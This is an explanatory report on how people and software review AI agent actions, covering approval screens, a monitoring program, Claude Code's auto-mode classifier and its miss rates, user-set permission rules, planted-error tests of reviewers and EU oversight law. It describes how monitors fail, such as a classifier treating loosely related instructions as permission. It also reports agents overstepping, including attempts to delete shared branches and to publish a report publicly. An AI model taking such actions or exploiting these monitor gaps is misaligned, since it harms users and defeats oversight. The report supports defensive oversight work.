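A plan can be easy to edit without showing the most important calculation. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem for Microsoft Excel. Eight people first tested an early version of their tool, which paused after each step, described it and highlighted the changed cells. All eight found the ability to correct a single step useful, but five hesitated to use it because they couldn't predict how a correction would affect later steps. Four said the highlighted cells didn't show how the agent had calculated the values.

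The researchers then built an agent called Pista. Before it starts, Pista lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values, and the user can change the list. It then pauses whenever it has changed data or a formula, or made a choice that affects later steps. Each time, it explains the step and shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills. If the user's correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them in a separate branch and keeps the original, so the user can compare the two.

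If one formula fills 500 cells, showing the formula can save a lot of checking, because a reviewer who understands it doesn't have to inspect every cell. A plan for the invoices could likewise show the rule for finding overdue ones instead of the long list that rule produces.

Twelve graduate students and four finance professionals each did one spreadsheet task with Pista and another with a version that had none of these features. The simpler version made all the changes at once and gave a summary, so people could review only the finished sheet. They found an average of 2.12 problems per session with Pista and 1.75 without it, including problems that the tool itself pointed out. Sabouri and colleagues report that this difference was not significant. People met 53% of the task's requirements with Pista and 50% without it, which the researchers describe as comparable.

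Participants described things they would otherwise have missed. One said the explanations drew attention to a formatting rule they wouldn't have thought to check. Five said the list of decisions flagged discrepancies, and one of them thought the result would have been zero if they hadn't gone back to look.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people who take part in the work notice errors they would miss in a later review. That may be true of these cases, but the conclusion relies on people's guesses about what they would have overlooked. In the direct comparison with reviewing a finished sheet, the difference was about one extra problem in every three sessions, which could be chance.

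The evidence that people understood the work better is stronger. When they explained what the agent had done and why, they made 4.38 relevant points on average with Pista and 2.94 without it. Their corrections were shorter, at about 13 words instead of 28, because they could refer to one step without describing the whole task again. An accountant who has to defend the figures to an auditor would benefit from understanding the work better, even without finding more errors.

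People also trusted Pista more, and one person said they therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". The researchers argue that people had good reason for this trust because they had checked the steps. But the finished spreadsheets met only about half the requirements with either version, so the results gave little reason for the extra trust.

### Showing what the steps add up to

Pista explains each step as it happens, but sometimes steps that look acceptable individually don't look acceptable together. In the auditor example from Hossain and colleagues, the user has allowed the agent to send only summary totals, but the agent asks to send an ordinary-looking file that contains full invoice rows. The researchers designed an approval screen for such cases.

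The screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action, file and recipient. A short statement above the approval buttons explains that the agent made the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The reviewer has to decide whether this breaks the restriction, because the statement doesn't cover that. The reviewer can open the two earlier steps that support the statement.

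A monitoring program produces the statement from its own record of what the agent does, without using the agent's description. Whenever the agent creates a file, the program records all of the file's sources. A report made from a spreadsheet of invoice rows stays linked to those rows, whatever the report is named. If the record is incomplete, the program reports the answer as unknown.

Each of the study's four groups of 20 volunteers saw a different screen.

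| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 31.6 |
| Details, original instruction and log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 43.0 |

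Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing the same facts around the consequence cut unsafe approvals by another eight percentage points, but the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from about 20 points fewer to 4 points more. The evidence is therefore stronger for showing the original instruction and the earlier steps than for using the summary sentence. People also seemed to decide about five seconds faster with the summary than with the log.

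The one-sentence summary didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People who had both the log and the summary approved seven of 30 such requests. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short for these cases, and that a small diagram might work better.

The fuller screens also take more time and block more legitimate work. If people reviewed 20,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, they would stop 76 of the dangerous ones with the consequence screen, compared with 45 with the short description. They would also refuse about 2,820 safe requests, up from 1,660, which is about 37 for each dangerous request stopped in both cases. At the median speeds, the reviews would take about 184 hours instead of 91. These rates may not hold at work, where violations are much rarer than in the study. The extra time and refusals would be much easier to justify for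 payments than for routine file searches.

People also have to rely on the monitoring program. In a separate test, it detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and gave inconclusive results for six. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so we don't know whether they would notice a wrong one. A confident summary could do harm. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, for example, made people more confident in wrong answers.

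For the invoices, a useful statement would be that the company is about to pay one supplier 25 days before the agreed date. The program could produce this statement only if it had access to the payment terms. It would also need information that early payment matters, because the manager never told the agent not to pay early.

### Making people stop and think

Other designs present the same information but try to change how people use it. Cognitive forcing makes people think for themselves before they can accept an AI's output, for example by having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others in which such designs reduced over-reliance on AI recommendations, although people found the most effective designs the most frustrating.

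Ghosh and colleagues' experiment with AI plans didn't clearly repeat that success. People did the exercises after seeing both the plan and the finished draft and rating how ready the work was. They could still reconsider, but they didn't have to form an independent view first.

People who looked for the plan's assumptions changed their rating more often than those who did no exercise, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for differences between people and tasks. They also counted changes in either direction, and a changed rating doesn't necessarily mean that someone found an error.

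People's opinions of the exercises did not reliably indicate how well the exercises worked. The group that did both exercises gave the highest ratings for helpfulness, but did not accept significantly fewer faulty outputs than the other groups. Of the 12 people interviewed separately, six preferred looking for assumptions, four preferred asking what would happen if a key step failed, and one preferred no exercise.

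In one interview, the assumptions exercise worked as intended. A participant who didn't know how to start checking a draft went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed access to information it didn't have. But a language model had written most of the answers people could choose from, so a reviewer of the invoice plan might see several sensible assumptions listed and not think to add the missing one about thirty days.

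A lighter approach is for the agent to express uncertainty. In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) argue that a phrase such as "I'm not sure" encourages people to verify an agent's answer. They studied these phrases in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, and found that they improved people's experience of using the agent.

People who used the agent's explanations to check answers reported less trust and less reliance than those who looked at the sources, but found the process smoother. These results don't show which method finds more errors, because higher trust is useful only when the answer is right. Asisof and colleagues also stress that people need some expertise to check an answer efficiently.

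For the invoices, the manager would probably need both methods. The agent's explanation could reveal that it counts thirty days from the printed date, and the supplier's contract would show that this is wrong. A cue might prompt the manager to check, but only if the agent showed some doubt.

### Turning the invoice assumption into a question

It is safer to have the agent state its rule whether or not it has doubts. The first line of the plan could become:

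> 1. Find overdue invoices. An invoice counts as overdue more than 30 days after its printed date.

This is an improvement, because the flaw is now in the part of the plan that the manager reads. But someone who is busy may still accept it, since thirty days is a common payment term. A question with examples would be harder to pass over. The agent could look for invoices that different rules would treat differently, and show them before asking for approval:

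> **When does an invoice become overdue?** The answer changes which of these invoices the company pays today, 5 April.

| Printed date | Terms on the purchase order | Last day to pay, counting 30 days | Last day to pay, using the agreed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 60 days | 31 March | 30 April |
| 20 March | 14 days | 19 April | 3 April |

For example, a plan might let its reviewer choose between using the terms agreed with each supplier, counting 30 days from the printed date, or sending the question to someone who knows the suppliers.

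The two rules produce opposite results for both invoices, so the manager can see that the choice matters without memorizing any supplier's terms or reading any code. The table also includes the late invoice, which a list of payments would leave out.

Nobody seems to have tested this particular screen, but several findings support parts of it. In Kumar and colleagues' spreadsheet study, people answered most of the questions an agent asked before planning. Five of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI wanted more questions when a request was vague, and two preferred to get several at once. The survey of approval screens also recommends asking such questions during planning, when the person is already thinking about the task. It cites work on software tasks where letting the agent ask for clarification raised its success rate by up to 74%.

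An agent can't ask about every word in a plan, and a manager who gets ten questions for each payment run will soon pick the first answer every time. It is reasonable for the agent to ask only when another plausible answer would change the result. If two plausible rules produce the same list of payments, the agent can state which one it used.

The comparison still works only if someone recorded the terms. If a supplier agreed to them only over the phone, both columns may be wrong, which is partly why the third answer is included.

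Once the manager has chosen, the agent has to apply the answer correctly, so the approval screen for step 5 should list each supplier's terms and due date beside the amount. If the agent has gone back to counting thirty days, the manager will see a payment on 5 April next to a due date of 30 April.

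## Which approvals can software take over, and how can the remaining human check be tested?

A manager can study a table of due dates before one monthly payment run, but nobody will read forty such tables a day. For people to review a few of an agent's actions properly, software has to handle the rest. Designers usually sort the actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do if they were wrong.

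*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls this arrangement an approval gate. The software first blocks any action on a list of forbidden ones, then lets any action on a list of low-risk ones run without asking. Anything on neither list goes to a person. Because the software checks the forbidden list first, a broad permission can't override it. If a company forbids its agent to change suppliers' bank details, the agent still can't change them when another rule allows it to edit supplier records.

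The person reviews whatever neither list covers, so the lists determine how many prompts the person sees. Huang and Zhou point out that coarse categories delay harmless work, while very fine ones take a lot of upkeep.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives banks a scale of twelve classes of action. The scale runs from reading data, which leaves nothing to undo, to creating further agents, which multiplies the possible failures. Each institution decides which classes need approval. The table applies some of the classes to the invoice run, with one plausible treatment for each.

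| Action | Class | Can anyone undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find overdue invoices | Read | Nothing to undo | Runs freely |
| Match purchase orders, remove disputed invoices | Analyse | Nothing to undo | Runs freely |
| Draft the payments | Draft for a person | Yes | Runs freely |
| Submit the payments | Move funds | No | A person approves |
| Notify the suppliers | External communication | Hardly | A person approves |
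| Change the agent's own permissions | Access change | No, and it increases other risks | Blocked |

This puts the human check just before the money leaves, but the flawed search for overdue invoices runs without a check. The person approving the payments therefore still needs a screen that shows each supplier's due date.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode works in a similar way, except that a second AI model makes most of the decisions that Huang and Zhou would leave to a person. Anthropic's engineering post divides the agent's actions into three groups:

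1. Reading and searching files runs freely because it changes nothing. Actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule run freely too. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run freely, since developers can review and reverse them in the project's version history.
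3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, goes to a classifier, the AI model that allows or blocks each action.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules about what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it to outsiders, weakening security, running code from unknown sources, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems. The classifier also judges whether the user authorized the action, and is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

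The classifier makes each decision in one or two stages. The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning, and errs towards blocking. Used alone, it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions in a sample from Anthropic's employees. The second stage reasons about the actions that the first one flagged, and reduces false alarms to 0.4%. But it also raises the share of overstepping actions that get through from about 7% to 17% in Anthropic's small test set. The company has since strengthened the classifier. After a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns against applying that figure to ordinary work.

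In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but classified a loosely related instruction as permission. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed change, and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. This makes it harder to manipulate but leaves it unable to check many facts. With the invoices, a similar classifier would receive the manager's request and the command to pay a supplier, but not the purchase order with the sixty-day terms. It might hold up the payment because the manager never named that supplier, but it couldn't check whether the payment was due.

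When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job, though it may also ask the user. In one session at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public website. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval, or stops if it is running without a user interface. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending code or passwords outside the company. Anyone who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

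### Harm in real sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than under manual approval (6.3%). The sessions dated from May and June 2026, and the account holders had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored harm from 0 to 10, and "serious" meant at least 7, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. The difference held at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

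The comparison has another weakness besides users choosing their own mode. The percentages depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose, as a made-up example, that they flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then turn up in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, so manual approval would look slightly safer. Without the real flagging rates, we can't tell from the comparison which mode does less harm.

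Anthropic concedes in its engineering post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, which is consistent with its advice to review high-stakes production changes by hand. That advice depends on careful reviewers, and most of Anthropic's paid testers did not review carefully.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans. The safety figures all come from Claude Code, and the same check may protect office work less well, because an office worker's files may have no version history and a sent email has none.

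### When people write the rules themselves

People could also decide in advance what an agent may do, which would spare them many prompts without leaving the decisions to another model. Yan tested this in the August 2026 experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Of these, 34 decided on every action themselves, and 44 had an AI model that let some actions run and referred the rest to them. The other 35 set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

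| Result | Decided on every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions stopped | 142 of 238 (60%) | 166 of 308 (54%) | 97 of 245 (40%) |
| Excessive actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people with their own rules stopped the fewest excessive actions. After statistical adjustment, the share they stopped was 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on everything, and 14.5 points lower than with automated review. Only the first difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Their rules also didn't reliably save time.

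Yan doesn't report a direct test between deciding on every action and automated review. The gap in the table is about six points. Treating every decision as independent gives a rough 95% range from 3 points in favour of automated review to 14 points in favour of deciding on every action. The true range is probably wider, because each person made seven of the decisions. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that either design stops more excessive actions than the other.

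People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, probably largely because the categories were so broad. A rule about spending had to cover both a $35 ride to the airport, which the task required, and a $25 lounge pass that nobody requested. Neither "allow" nor "never" would have let people buy the ride without the pass. Before setting their rules, people had answered questions about two examples in each category. When their two answers differed, they chose "ask" for that category 53 of 66 times.

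Breadth doesn't explain everything, though. None of the required actions involved private information, so choosing "never" for it wouldn't have blocked any of them, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known this in advance, and may have wanted to keep the option of allowing such an action. Yan didn't collect their reasons.

An "ask" rule postpones the decision until a prompt appears, and people usually approved the action at that point. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. People also approved 24 of 56 actions that matched an example they had earlier answered "never" to.

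It's surprising that this group approved more than the other two, since everyone read the same descriptions. Some of the strictest people had chosen "never" and so received no prompt, which raises the approval rate. But that can't explain the whole gap, because 19 of the 35 people approved some unrequested travel insurance at a prompt, which is 54% even if everyone who got no prompt would have refused. Among the people who decided on every action, 12 of 34 (35%) approved some. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. More than half of this group also joined in a later recruitment round that filled only this condition, although the result was similar among the 16 from the original random assignment.

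Yan suggests that software could turn repeated approvals into a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one colleague, and ask the user to confirm it. That would give people an option between "always" and "ask me every time". But the approvals have to reflect real decisions, so Salerno and colleagues' warning about learning from tired or hurried clicks applies here too.

### Why the tester experiment came out so differently

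In Yan's study automated review did no better than people, whereas in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers it did far better. Much of the difference arises because Yan's model could only allow an action or refer it to the person. It referred all seven excessive actions, so a person made the final decision on them in both groups. The study therefore compares people who saw 18 prompts with people who saw 10, rather than a model with a person.

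If Yan's software had blocked every action that the model referred, it would have stopped all the excessive actions, but also three of the 11 that the task required: throwing away a promotional email, booking the airport ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Anthropic's auto mode does block actions, and its 89% catch rate reflects that blocking.

People in Yan's study also did much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants only had to supervise the agent, they read a plain description of each action, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. Anthropic's testers were in the middle of a coding task and saw one bad command among many harmless ones.

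The actions also differed. Anthropic built auto mode to catch destructive and irreversible commands and tested it on clearly dangerous ones. The actions Yan counted as excessive included some that many people would welcome, such as the phone call to confirm a flight. Yan also cites a stress test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some oversteps when the request was deliberately ambiguous. Software can probably take over most prompts about destructive technical commands, where people perform badly. There is much less evidence that it can tell whether someone would welcome an unrequested purchase.

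### Testing the reviewer

An organization that keeps some approvals for people needs to find out whether those people stop anything. In their September 2026 working draft, Hsu and colleagues propose that an organization must do this to claim human approval. They sort agents into tiers of autonomy. In one tier, the agent carries out a multi-step task and a person approves every important action. In the next tier up, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

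A bank can place an agent in the less autonomous tier only if the approval log shows that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent belongs in the more autonomous tier, even if its settings require approval for each action.

The most direct test is to plant errors. The software occasionally shows the reviewer a wrong proposal and blocks it if they approve it. In the invoice run, a test could add a supplier payment that isn't due for another 25 days. It could also remove a late invoice from the list, which is harder to notice because nothing on the screen is wrong. The test also has to count how many sound payments the reviewer refuses, so that it gives a false-alarm rate as well as a catch rate.

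A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer stops 12 out of 20, the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Even a reviewer who stops all 20 could be missing up to about 14% of such errors. At one a week, planting 20 errors takes almost five months, so a department would learn more by pooling the results of several reviewers. Planting errors more often gives a faster answer, but reviewers who see an error every day will probably check more carefully than those who see one a year.

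Hsu and colleagues combine measures that each have their own weakness, including planted errors and whether the screen shows what the action will affect.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The share of known errors that a reviewer stops | It covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant |
| Decision time | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the screen | A long delay may mean that the reviewer was at lunch |
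| Edits and rejections | Whether reviewers ever intervene | A good agent gives them little reason to, and some edits are a matter of taste |
| Second review of a sample | Real errors that the first reviewer let through | Rare errors need a large sample, and the second reviewer misses some too |

For the second review, another person checks a random selection of approved work, ideally without knowing who approved it or how quickly. The sample often has to be bigger than people expect. If one approved payment run in 100 contains an error, a sample of 50 runs has a 60% chance of containing no errors. A sample needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of containing at least one error. A company with one payment run a month would do better to sample individual payments.

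The proposal still needs testing in practice. Hsu and colleagues say it is an open question which patterns in an approval log show careful review, and whether tests of complacency predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. They also call for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people. A reviewer who fears for their job might start refusing sound payments to be safe.

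If a reviewer does badly, one remedy is to add a second signature, and another is to have software enforce limits. Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent that runs without approval inside well-tested limits may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable human fallback. For the invoices, the payment system could cap the total paid out each day, or refuse to pay before the due date in the supplier's record. The second rule would stop the early payment every time if the record is right.

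### When a high approval rate is the goal

Product designers may see a high approval rate as a good sign. Yocco's *Designing For Agentic AI* recommends showing people a plan before any payment or irreversible action, and proposes a target of more than 85% of plans accepted without edits. If people choose to handle more than 10% of cases themselves, it advises the team to review the model.

These are reasonable ways to measure whether an agent writes useful plans, but they don't show whether anyone reads them, because a person who accepts every plan unread scores 100%. A department that approved 99% of its payment runs in three seconds each would meet the target, but under the banking proposal it could no longer claim to have human approval. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and would miss the target, although many of them are presumably asking for improvements when they reject one.

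Yocco describes the targets as benchmarks that teams should adjust for risk. Some of the article's other measures concern attention, such as whether test participants can list a plan's steps ten seconds after it disappears, and whether people spend longer on plans the agent marks as uncertain. The finance manager could do well on both and still pay the wrong suppliers, since someone can remember all six steps without knowing how the agent defines "overdue". A team could keep the 85% target as a measure of the agent, but it would need to plant errors to measure the reviewer.

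### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight for some systems. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the organization that uses it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do the overseeing must be able to:

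- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organization acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

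Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these include stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI embedded in products that EU safety law regulates. An agent that screens job applicants is probably covered, but one that pays supplier invoices probably isn't.

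These requirements don't apply yet. An amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026 postponed the start date for the stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 as the date for the embedded systems. Most systems already in use when the requirements start to apply will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

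The part of the AI Act about automation bias may have little effect. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, an employer who gives one person 500 approvals a day creates a problem that the software's maker can't solve. The analysis also examines how hard it is to enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. Awareness may not help much anyway, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent automation bias.

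Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't mention planted errors. But a company that measured how many errors its reviewers catch would have much better evidence of effective oversight than one that only warned them about automation bias.
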